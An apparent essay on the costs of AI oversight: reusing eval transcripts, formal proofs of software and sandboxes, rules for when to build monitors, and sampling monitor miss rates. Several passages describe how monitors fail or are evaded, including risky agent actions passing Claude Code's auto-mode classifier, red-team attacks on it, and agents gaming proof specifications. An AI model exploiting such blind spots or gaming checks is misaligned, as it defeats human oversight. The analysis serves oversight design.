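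| Change since the stored run | What the developer can reuse |
|---|---|
| None | The score |
| New scoring method | The transcripts, which a judge can score again |
| Higher token limit | The successes, but failed tasks need another run |
| New scaffold | The choice of tasks, after a check, but not the score |
| New model | The choice of tasks, after a check, but not the score |

Saved transcripts are especially valuable for audits. If Anthropic wanted to look for a new kind of behaviour, one judge could score 362 stored conversations for about $50, without any new conversations.

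It can be hard to tell whether a model has changed. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping its name, and that resellers may serve compressed versions. A team can check by repeating a few tasks, but a small sample reveals only large changes. For an agent that used to succeed half the time, 50 new runs have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 20 percentage points, and cost about $92 at the leaderboard's average price.

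## Formal specifications and proofs

A benchmark covers only the situations its makers included. For ordinary software, a developer can sometimes prove that a program does the right thing on every possible input. Nobody can do this for a language model's behaviour, because nobody can write an exact definition of a harmless answer. But proofs about software can still replace part of the work of oversight, because AI models now write a great deal of code that people would otherwise have to review, and the sandbox that limits what an AI agent can reach is itself an ordinary program.

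### What a proof guarantees

A compression program's specification might require that compressing and then decompressing any file returns the original. The essay *log who watches the watchers* quotes a theorem of this kind about lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct.

In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues use a small program to show what tests can miss. If x is less than y, the program computes x/y, and otherwise it computes y/x. Two tests, with x = 4, y = 2 and with x = 8, y = 16, run every line without a fault. But the program divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1, and when x = −1 and y = 0. Someone trying to prove the program safe would have to show that the divisor is never zero, and would fail to do so for these inputs. Even thousands of passing random tests would show only that failures are rare.

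A machine-checked proof is a long series of small steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so checking it is mechanical. Finding the steps is much harder, because the author has to guess which intermediate facts will be useful and then prove those too. The checker can be small; Klein and colleagues estimate that an independent checker for their proof would take a few hundred lines of code. If the checker is sound, any proof it accepts is valid, even if the author was careless, dishonest or an AI model.

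In the break-even formula, a proof has a high build cost and a per-case cost of zero, since it covers every run of the program. But its guarantee depends on assumptions. The first proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written machine code were correct.

### What the seL4 proof cost

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and keeps programs apart. It has 8,700 lines of C, and in 2009 its developers finished proving that the code follows a complete specification of the kernel's behaviour. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, all written by hand, and took about 20 person-years.

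About nine person-years of the work on seL4 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 went into proof specific to seL4. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, including design and implementation, on its *Proof Statistics* page, and thinks it could do the work again in under 10. Klein and colleagues give a more detailed estimate for a second kernel of six person-years of proof and eight in total.

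Reusing the tools accounts for nine of the 14 person-years saved on proof, and the other five presumably come from experience. If every later kernel took six, the average for n kernels would be

6 + 14/n

person-years of proof. That is 13 for two kernels and 7.4 for ten.

Verifying the C code also revealed 144 bugs, after testing and early use had found 16. An earlier stage of the proof led to about 500 changes in the kernel's specifications, roughly half of them to correct faults in the design. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, 20 person-years cost $4 million, or about $10,000 for each of the nearly 400 faults these two stages found. That is probably cheap for software that controls a helicopter, though expensive for a word processor.

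Boeing flew an unmanned helicopter with seL4 on its mission computer. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that a red team with full control of an untrusted part of the system could not break out and affect the rest. The same team had successfully attacked earlier versions of the test vehicles. Klein and colleagues had deliberately kept the kernel general, so that developers could configure it for a new product without a new proof. This spreads the work of the proof over many products, but the kernel still has to change from time to time.

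### What later changes cost to re-prove

Klein and colleagues recorded how much work several kinds of change caused. The last column again assumes $200,000 per person-year.

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Work to re-prove | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation | Small | Low, roughly proportional to the change | Low |
| New command that combines existing ones | One day to design and write | Under one person-week | Under $4,000 |
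| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the prototype's code changed, 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years | $300,000 to $400,000 |
| New way for programs to reply to each other | Under 5% of the code | About one person-year | $200,000 |

The last change was small, but it took 17% as much effort as the original proof. It broke some of the kernel's invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every operation. For example, no two objects may overlap in memory. The team had proved about 80 invariants, which took 80% of the work in the first stage of the proof.

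Suppose a kernel has 100 operations and 80 invariants. Its developers have to show that each operation preserves each invariant, which takes 8,000 small proofs. If they rewrite one operation without changing the invariants, they have to redo at most 80 of these. Adding an invariant requires 100 new proofs, one for each operation, even though most of the code is unchanged. Changing an existing invariant can take far more work, because the proofs for the other invariants may have relied on it, and in the extreme case the developers have to recheck all 8,000.

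The number of changed lines is therefore a poor guide to how much work re-proving takes. In a message to the seL4 mailing list, Gerwin Klein (2015) called predicting that work "a bit of a black art". The team had kept the proofs up to date since 2009 and found the work significant but manageable. It chose changes that suited the existing design, asked for funding when outsiders wanted other features verified, and left some experimental features unproved for the time being. Verified code also needed less upkeep in one respect, because the team no longer had to fix implementation bugs in it.

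Repairing a proof by hand is much harder than retraining a probe, because it takes an expert who understands both the code and the existing proof.

### What AI has changed

For a long time, few developers could afford experts in formal verification. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) described it as a fringe pursuit that AI would bring into the mainstream. Early versions of Claude Code could complete many difficult proof steps, but Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that the agent still needed a human "project manager". Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about a blockchain's fee rules that took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. The team would now expect agents to do more than 95% of it, leaving about one day of human work. They know the proof well, but this is a guess they haven't tested by repeating the work.

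The largest demonstration came in October 2026, when Anthropic announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, made with the company Theorem (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

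It avoided the cost of writing specifications by reusing fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to a library in the hope of making it crash. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the steps:

1. The system compiles a library and its fuzz test into a single program, with extra checks that turn hidden memory errors into crashes.
2. It combines the program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and automatically generates a specification. This requires the program to finish without crashing on any input under 64 megabytes.
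3. Claude writes a proof in the language Rocq, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the system generates a new specification for the patched program. To discourage Claude from making the program trivially safe, the system penalises patches, and it logs them all for auditing.

Claude found hundreds of bugs on the way. Some occur only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach.

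A typical proof has about 600,000 lines. At an assumed ten tokens a line and $15 per million tokens, writing the finished text of one proof costs $90. Failed attempts add much more. In another Theorem project, models wrote about 33 lines of proof for every line the result needed, and at that rate each proof would cost about $3,000. This estimate excludes the tokens the model reads, which could raise the cost several times over. But even ten times the estimate, $30,000, would pay for less than two months of an expert's time.

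The comparison with seL4 exaggerates the progress, because the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel does, while most of the new proofs show only that a program doesn't crash during its fuzz test. The new proofs also apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor much less common than x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a similar proof for an x86 program, which AI models made with expert guidance, as a step towards reusable tools for x86.

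Agents can also help where no specification exists. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from CPython, the standard Python interpreter, into the proof language Lean. The agents tested each copy against the real interpreter on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything, and a second agent reviewed the result. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. So far it covers 16% of CPython.

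### One specification for a whole class of tasks

Theorem's *lf-lean* demonstrates another way, besides reusing fuzz tests, to avoid writing each specification by hand. For some kinds of work, such as translating a program into another language or making it faster, "correct" always means that the new program behaves like the old one. People can therefore write and review one specification generator, which takes any program of that kind and produces the exact theorem that its new version must satisfy.

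As a test, Theorem had AI models translate the 1,276 statements in the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean. For each statement, an agent writes a Lean version, a tool converts that version back into Rocq, and the agent proves that the result is equivalent to the original. A grader then checks the proof and rejects it if it relies on unapproved assumptions.

The difficult part for people was defining "equivalent". Under a simple definition, any two true statements are equivalent, so "1 = 1" would count as a correct translation of "my compiler is correct". Theorem's generator therefore also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond. Without this requirement, agents could have produced a thousand worthless translations, all with valid proofs.

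The models translated 1,237 statements, or 97%, without help. Six very hard statements blocked another 33, and a person spent about 15 hours solving those six. The models then finished the 33. Human work averaged about 42 seconds per statement across the whole set.

### Where the 350-fold speed-up comes from

Theorem reports that the project went 350 times faster than people could have done it. Nobody timed people doing the whole translation, so Theorem estimated that it would take 2.75 person-years, with three months for translating and 2.5 years for proving. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 5,500 hours, and dividing by the project's 15 hours gives about 370, close to the reported figure.

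The 2.5-year figure is based on the median rate in large verification projects between 2008 and 2022, about 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year. Theorem writes in its appendix that it applied this rate to 215,000 lines of proof, but that would give 84 person-years. Applying it to the textbook's roughly 6,000 lines of statements gives 2.3, which is much closer to the published figure. This is also the more sensible use of the rate, since it counts lines of verified code, not lines of proof.

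The median is a rough guide. At seL4's rate of about 300 verified lines per person-year, 6,000 lines would take 20 person-years. But textbook statements are probably easier than an operating system, so a skilled team might have needed much less than 2.5 years.

The 15 hours also cover only the six hardest statements and leave out the time Theorem's staff spent building the generator, the grader and the software that runs the agents. If building these took one person-year, the speed-up for this textbook was about 2.7-fold. Over ten textbooks of the same size and difficulty, it would rise to about 26-fold, because the generator would only have to be built once. The figure of 350 is best read as a rough estimate of the saving on each further textbook once the generator exists.

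Harder material could still need more help. Most statements of up to 16 lines were easy for the models, but most of those with 17 or more were hard. The generator saves people from specifying each new task, but it can't guarantee that a model will find the proof.

### Spreading the cost over 10, 100 and 1,000 tasks

To take an example with invented figures, suppose an expert needs 20 hours at $100 an hour to write and review a specification for one task, so each specification costs $2,000. A generator for the whole class of tasks costs $100,000, and each task then needs $20 of occasional human help. Computing the proofs costs the same either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

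| Tasks | Specifications by hand | With a generator | Generator cost per task | Per task if 10% don't fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20,000 | $100,200 | $10,020 | $10,220 |
| 100 | $200,000 | $102,000 | $1,020 | $1,220 |
| 1,000 | $2,000,000 | $120,000 | $120 | $320 |

The generator pays for itself after 51 tasks. The last column assumes that one task in ten has a peculiarity the generator can't handle, so that task needs its own specification. These exceptions add little to the cost of 10 tasks, but they account for $200 of the $320 cost of 1,000 tasks. Once a generator is used for enough tasks, extending it to cover a wider range of them saves more than building it more cheaply.

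Reuse also spreads mistakes, because an error in the generator affects all 1,000 programs rather than the single program a hand-written specification covers. Doubling the generator's cost to pay for a second, independent review would add only $100 per task at that volume, and would probably be worth it.

### What people still have to decide

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. The compression theorem would also hold for a program that leaves every file unchanged, because the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller.

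Lim and colleagues found a similar gap in the fuzz tests that Anthropic and Theorem used. They illustrate it with a made-up library for opening, reading and closing a data stream. The fuzz test reads only once, and a proof correctly shows that this never crashes. But if a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then another 40, the second read includes 16 bytes from beyond the end, because the library checks each read against the stream's total length instead of the number of bytes left.

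Lim and colleagues found that the fuzz tests for 29 of the real libraries include, on average, 22.1% of the functions available to other programs. For the widely used library cJSON, the figure was 6.5%. They then had AI agents write broader tests that can call the functions in any permitted order, and these tests include 89.3% of the functions. People checked the tests and didn't have to rewrite any. Lim and colleagues left out two large encryption libraries because a test covering more than 2,000 functions would be too long for anyone to review properly.

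No one has yet proved the broader tests, and doing so will be harder. A fuzz test makes one fixed sequence of calls from a fresh start. Allowing any sequence requires invariants that hold however many calls came before, and invariants are what made seL4 so expensive. The October proofs therefore provide little evidence of how cheaply AI can do the hardest part of verification.

AI can also help write specifications. *HarnessLLM* (2026) turned the existing tests of nine libraries into 294 small programs for a verification tool to check, taking an average of 145 seconds for each. The programs uncovered six memory bugs. But a specification based on existing tests can easily have the same gaps.

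Software can fail without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes bugs in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. For example, a banking program could let one customer read another's statements even if it were proven never to crash. Before a proof can rule out this kind of bug, somebody has to notice that the rule exists and write it down.

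In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalise some of the company's own code, which produced 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They welcome this as a way to find bugs, but argue that it doesn't establish whether the code is correct. Their employer sells verification services, so they have a commercial reason to stress the need for experts. The seL4 team made the same point about its own work years earlier, noting that a proof that code follows its specification doesn't show that the specified behaviour is what anyone intended. The team therefore also proved separate security properties, such as that no program can change data without permission.

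### When requirements change too often

AI has made it much cheaper to change code while the specification stays the same. Anthropic and Theorem's system can regenerate its specification for each new version of a library, so the main cost is computing. At a rough estimate of $3,000 per proof, re-proving one fuzz test monthly costs $36,000 a year, and re-proving it daily costs about $1.1 million, unless the agent can reuse most of the old proof.

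A change in what the software is supposed to do is more expensive, because people have to decide on the new rule and check that the specification expresses it. In the worked example, suppose revising the generator costs $30,000 for each such change. The generator saves $1,980 per task, so it needs at least 16 tasks between changes just to cover the revisions. If the requirements change after every ten tasks, the generator loses money however long it stays in use.

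Prototypes are therefore poor candidates for formal verification, as are products whose designers are still learning what customers want. Human review and ordinary tests are cheaper in these cases because they lose less of their value when the plan changes. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the safer investment, and recommends combining proofs with other protections for larger ones.

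For a company that runs AI agents, the sandbox is probably the best candidate for a formal proof. A rule such as "the agent can't write outside this folder" may stay the same for years while the company replaces the model every two months, and the proof doesn't depend on which model is inside. But the proof doesn't cover what the agent does within the folder, so the company would still need monitors for that.

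## Build now, wait, or combine methods

The break-even formula depends on how many cases there will be and how long the tool will last, and a company often knows neither when it launches a product. A new coding agent may attract ten thousand users or ten million, and the model behind it may stay in use for two months or a year. Computer scientists and economists have worked out rules for making such choices with much less information.

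### Paying per case first, then building

A skier who doesn't know how many days they will ski can rent skis each day or buy a pair. A good rule is to rent until the total rent paid equals the purchase price, and then buy. *Competitive snoopy caching* (Karlin, Manasse and colleagues, 1988) describes this problem in computers whose processors keep copies of the same data. Updating a spare copy takes a little work each time, while deleting it avoids those updates but takes a lot of work if a processor needs it again. The computer scientist Richard Karp later introduced the ski example, according to *Higher-dimensional Golden Section, Generalized Fibonacci Sequence, and Multiple Online Leasing* (2026).

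For oversight, the rule is to review cases by hand until the reviews have cost as much as building the tool would, and then build it. Suppose the tool costs F to build and nothing to run, each review costs c, and n cases arrive in total. A lab that knew n in advance would pay the smaller of c·n and F.

- If c·n is less than F, the lab never builds. It pays c·n, the same as with perfect foresight.
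- If c·n is F or more, the lab pays F for reviews and F for the tool, or 2F. Perfect foresight would have cost F.

The rule therefore never costs more than twice the ideal. No other fixed switching point has a better worst case, because if the lab switches after spending x and the cases then stop, it has paid x + F, which is at least twice the smaller of x and F.

With F = $200,000 and reviews at $2, the lab switches after 100,000 cases.

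| Cases that arrive | Review, then build | Build at once | Always review | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 100,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |

Adding a running cost for the tool changes little. At a cent per case, the lab switches after about 100,500 cases and spends at most 1.995 times the ideal amount.

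A lab can lower the worst-case average by choosing its switching point at random. Karlin, Manasse and colleagues, in *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems*, derived the best way to do this. The chance of switching after spending x rises in proportion to e^(x/F), up to a limit of x = F. If reviewing all the cases would cost z, and z is at most F, the expected cost is

z·e^(z/F)/(e − 1) + z·(e − e^(z/F))/(e − 1) = z·e/(e − 1)

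The first term covers the switching points the lab reaches before the cases run out, and the second covers the rest. The result is e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the ideal for every z up to F, and the ratio is the same for larger z.

But 1.58 is an average, and a lab that builds one monitor gets only one draw. Cui and Dinitz (2025) point out in *Controlling tail risk in two-slope ski rental* that the random rule has a fairly large chance of doing worse than the simple one. If the cases stop after 50,000, for example, there is a 38% chance that the lab has already built the tool and paid over $200,000 in total. Under the simple rule, it would have paid only for the reviewing, which costs $100,000.

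A company that has launched many products can do better by using its records. Suppose half of its products end after 20,000 cases and half reach a million. Building at once costs $200,000, and the standard rule costs $220,000 on average. Reviewing the first 20,000 cases by hand and building only if more arrive costs $140,000 on average. Karlin and colleagues showed that switching at the best point for a known pattern of demand also costs at most 1.58 times the ideal on average. Forecasts based on past records can be wrong when a new product is unlike the old ones, so *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) limits how far a forecast can move the switching point.

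### When an update destroys the tool

Suppose the lab reviews 100,000 cases by hand before building its tool, and an update makes the tool useless 10,000 cases later. The tool cost $200,000 and saved $20,000. The lab has spent $400,000 in total, while reviewing all 110,000 cases by hand would have cost $220,000.

If the tool works on only one release, the lab should reset its running total of spending to zero after each update. The rule then costs at most twice the lowest possible amount for each release. A lab with 50,000 cases per release that carries its total over will spend $200,000 to build a tool just as the second release ends, too late to use it. If the lab resets the total, it never builds and pays $100,000 per release, which is the lowest possible cost.

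Most stale tools need only a repair, and the lab can use the same rule to decide when to pay for it. If the repair costs $50,000, the lab first reviews 25,000 cases by hand. If the lab has kept its labelled texts and retraining costs $2,000, it first reviews only 1,000 cases by hand.

Some tools last for a known time, like the Bahncard, a German railway card that gives a discount on every ticket until it expires. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for the Bahncard Problem* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best fixed rule for deciding when to buy the card. The rule counts only full-price tickets bought recently, within a period as long as the card's validity. A lab deciding whether to build a monitor that will last a year should likewise count only the past year's reviews.

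Zhao and colleagues also tested rules that use forecasts. A traveller who trusts the forecast alone may buy a card for a single cheap trip. Their rule buys a card only when past spending and predicted spending are both high enough. This rule suits a railway card better than a monitor. If the forecast is always too low, the traveller never buys a half-price card, which at most doubles the cost. A lab that never builds a monitor for the same reason could pay up to 200 times as much as necessary, because a $2.00 review costs 200 times as much as a one-cent check.

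### The value of waiting

Even a tool worth building can be worth postponing. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now yields an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields $386, because the owner avoids building a factory that would lose money. Building now would be better only if the factory cost less than $642.

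Waiting has this value because the owner can't get back money spent on building and can still build later. With a monitor, only part of that money is lost, because the labelled texts keep much of their value. A lab that is unsure about its traffic can therefore start collecting labels now and postpone the rest of the work.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculated how far a project's benefits should exceed its cost before a company invests. If the value of the project has no trend, typically moves by 14% a year, and interest is 2%, the company should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. The benefits need to exceed the cost by only 4% if the value falls by 25% a year on average. The margin also shrinks if the project might suddenly become worthless. If that happens once every two years on average, the margin is about 15% by their formula.

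Oversight tools go out of date quickly, so the twofold margin is probably far too large for most of them. But their short useful life also reduces their benefits, so fewer are worth building.

Falling prices are another reason to wait, and they can fall quickly, as they have for machine-checked proofs. If we ignore interest, a lab should wait as long as the cost of building a tool falls by more each month than the tool would save. Suppose a tool costs $200,000 to build today and that cost falls by 10% a month, which is $20,000 in the first month. The lab should build now if the tool would save $30,000 a month, but wait if it would save $15,000.

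The wait is short, though, because each 10% drop takes less off the price than the last. After three months the tool costs $145,800, and another month would lower the price by only $14,580. By then the lab has gained just $9,200, since it avoided $54,200 of build costs but gave up $45,000 of savings. It also needs to know how fast prices will fall. The random switching rule doesn't require this forecast. *Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2019) extends the rule to prices that fall over time and shows that the lab still pays at most about 1.58 times the ideal on average.

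Harm during the wait can easily outweigh the $9,200. Suppose the tool would also stop two failures a month that spot checks miss, and each failure costs $5,000. The tool is then worth $25,000 a month rather than $15,000, and the lab should build it now. When failures could be catastrophic, waiting a few months to save on the build cost is very hard to justify.

Waiting also delays what a team learns by building. OpenAI's later rounds of instruction training took about a third as long as the first. A lab that waits benefits only from what others publish or sell. If half of the 10% monthly fall in price comes from a lab's own practice, waiting lowers the price by only $10,000 in the first month, so building now is better even if the tool would save only $15,000 that month.

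### One blind spot repeated in every case

A tool usually makes the same mistake every time, while a reviewer who overlooks a dangerous command today may catch it tomorrow. If reviewers each miss 17% of dangerous commands independently, the chance that ten in a row miss the same command is about 1 in 50 million. Tired people tend to overlook the same things, so human errors aren't fully independent and the real chance is higher. A tool with the same average miss rate may let the command through all ten times, and an attacker who finds such a gap can keep using it.

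The 17% is the miss rate Anthropic measured when it tested the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. With so few actions, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every fix did more harm than good.

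When a fix does exist, it reaches every user at once, while retraining a thousand human reviewers would take much longer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the same classifier for two weeks, and Anthropic strengthened it by giving it more information about the systems it protects. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

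But the lab first has to find the blind spot, and the tool's flags are no help because a missed case doesn't raise one. People therefore need to read a random sample of the cases the tool passes. Suppose a monitor checks a million cases and flags 10,000, and reviewers confirm that 800 of these are harmful. They also read 3,000 of the 990,000 cases it passed, for $15,000 at $5 each, and find three harmful ones. That suggests the monitor missed about 990 cases:

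990,000 × 3/3,000 = 990

The estimated miss rate is 990/(990 + 800), or 55%. With only three cases to go on, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 78%. Even a rough estimate is useful, because a lab that looked only at the 800 confirmed flags might have thought the monitor was working well.

Showing that a monitor is good takes a larger sample. To show that it misses less than 20% of harmful cases, the lab has to establish that fewer than 200 got through. By the rule of three, that takes about 15,000 checks that find no harmful cases, which would cost roughly $74,000.

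The lab can find more failures for the same money by sampling heavily from cases that scored just below the threshold. It should still draw part of the sample from all passed cases, because a case in a blind spot may score very low.

### Concentrating checks on the riskiest actions

Careful checks are more affordable if only a few actions need them. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, calculates that making 0.1% of an AI system's actions 100 times as expensive adds only about 10% to the total cost. If a share q of actions costs m times as much as usual, the extra cost is

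q(m − 1)

For Gooen's figures, this gives 0.001 × 99, or 9.9%. The result depends heavily on q. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), about 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions appeared to be irreversible. Making these actions 100 times as expensive would add 79% to the total cost, while making them ten times as expensive would add about 7%. Having people review them at $5 each would cost $40,000 per million agent actions, compared with $5 million for reviewing every action.

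These actions aren't necessarily dangerous. For example, emailing a customer counts as irreversible, but most such emails are harmless. The ratings can also miss harm that comes from a series of innocent-looking steps, because Anthropic had Claude rate each action separately.

A lab has to know which actions are risky before it can concentrate its checks on them. When a reader of *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* asked what the "top n%" of tasks was a percentage of, the reply gave examples, such as work on a production database, but no definition. Gooen acknowledges that risk may be spread too widely for this approach to work, but doesn't expect it to be.

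The expensive check can only stop dangerous actions that are selected for it. If the selection step catches 80% of dangerous actions and the expensive check stops 99% of those, the system stops about 79%. Making the expensive check perfect would add less than one percentage point, while raising the selection rate to 90% would add about ten, so improving the selection should usually come first.

Claude Code's auto mode already selects which actions to check in this way. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no check, while most shell commands and web requests go to the classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person to take over approvals.

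An independent test suggests that this selection can fail. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Claude attempted 142 risky actions in scenarios about maintaining software systems, and auto mode let 115 of them through. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 never reached the classifier, so a better classifier wouldn't have stopped them. The report is second-hand, and an LLM did much of the labelling, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

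Gooen's other suggestion, restricting access, avoids much of the selection problem. Companies give only a few trusted employees access to the bank account, and everyone else has to send them a request. A lab could similarly give one closely monitored agent the sole right to change its production database. The lab then wouldn't have to predict which of a million actions might damage the database, because the other agents couldn't change it.

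### Sharing a tool between labs

A small lab may never have enough traffic to recover a tool's cost on its own. In the earlier worked example, a monitor that cost $325,000 over six releases broke even at 27,200 cases per release. A lab with 8,000 cases per release would save only about $95,500 over the six releases and lose about $229,500. If five such labs, with 40,000 cases per release between them, share one monitor that reads text, each pays $65,000 and comes out about $30,500 ahead. At least four such labs would need to share the monitor to break even.

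The calculation assumes that all five labs can share one recheck and one repair per update. If each lab runs its own model and updates it on its own schedule, some of the upkeep has to be repeated for each lab. The table uses the costs from the worked example, with five updates per lab and a 40% chance that each update requires a repair.

| What the five labs share | Total cost over six releases | Break-even cases per release, all labs | Gain or loss at 40,000 |
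|---|---|---|---|
| Build, rechecks and repairs | $325,000 | 27,200 | +$153,000 |
| Build and repairs | $425,000 | 35,600 | +$53,000 |
| Build only, with $50,000 repairs | $825,000 | 69,100 | −$347,000 |
| Build only, with $2,000 retraining | $345,000 | 28,900 | +$133,000 |

A text classifier belongs in one of the first two rows, because a repair for one lab usually helps the others. Probes belong in the last two, because each lab has to refit the probe to its own model's activations. If each repair costs $50,000, upkeep alone costs each lab $125,000 over six releases, more than the $95,500 the lab saves, so bringing in more labs wouldn't help. Sharing becomes worthwhile again if retraining is cheap and the labs share their labelled texts.

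Pindyck similarly distinguishes investments that only one firm can use, such as its advertising, from those useful to a whole industry, such as a steel plant. Probe weights are more like the firm-specific investments, while labelled texts are more like the industry-wide ones, although privacy rules may prevent a lab from sharing texts that came from its users.

Each lab would also prefer that somebody else pay for the monitor. If one lab builds and publishes it, the other four save money without contributing. A supplier can avoid this by charging for each check. The five labs together send it 240,000 cases over six releases, so it needs to charge about $1.36 a case, which is less than a $2.00 review. With only two customers, it would have to charge about $3.40, more than the price of a review, and nobody would buy. The first customers may therefore need a subsidy or a promise that others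 will join.

A large lab can also pay for tools that everyone can use, as Google did with Gemma Scope and Anthropic with Petri. It may also cover costs for its own users, as Anthropic did in August 2026 when it stopped charging Claude Code users on most subscription plans for the extra tokens that auto mode's classifier uses.

Governments and charities could fund tools that no lab has a commercial reason to build. Their choice would depend partly on what they can check. Redwood Research argues that governments that require particular safety measures have to choose them in advance and favour those outsiders can verify, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most for the money.

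Labs that share a monitor also share its blind spots, so an attacker who gets past it at one lab can try the same method at the other four. The labs can split the cost of looking for these gaps, which would bring the $74,000 human sample to about $15,000 each. But a pooled sample measures only the average miss rate, and a monitor that works well at four labs may still fail at the fifth.
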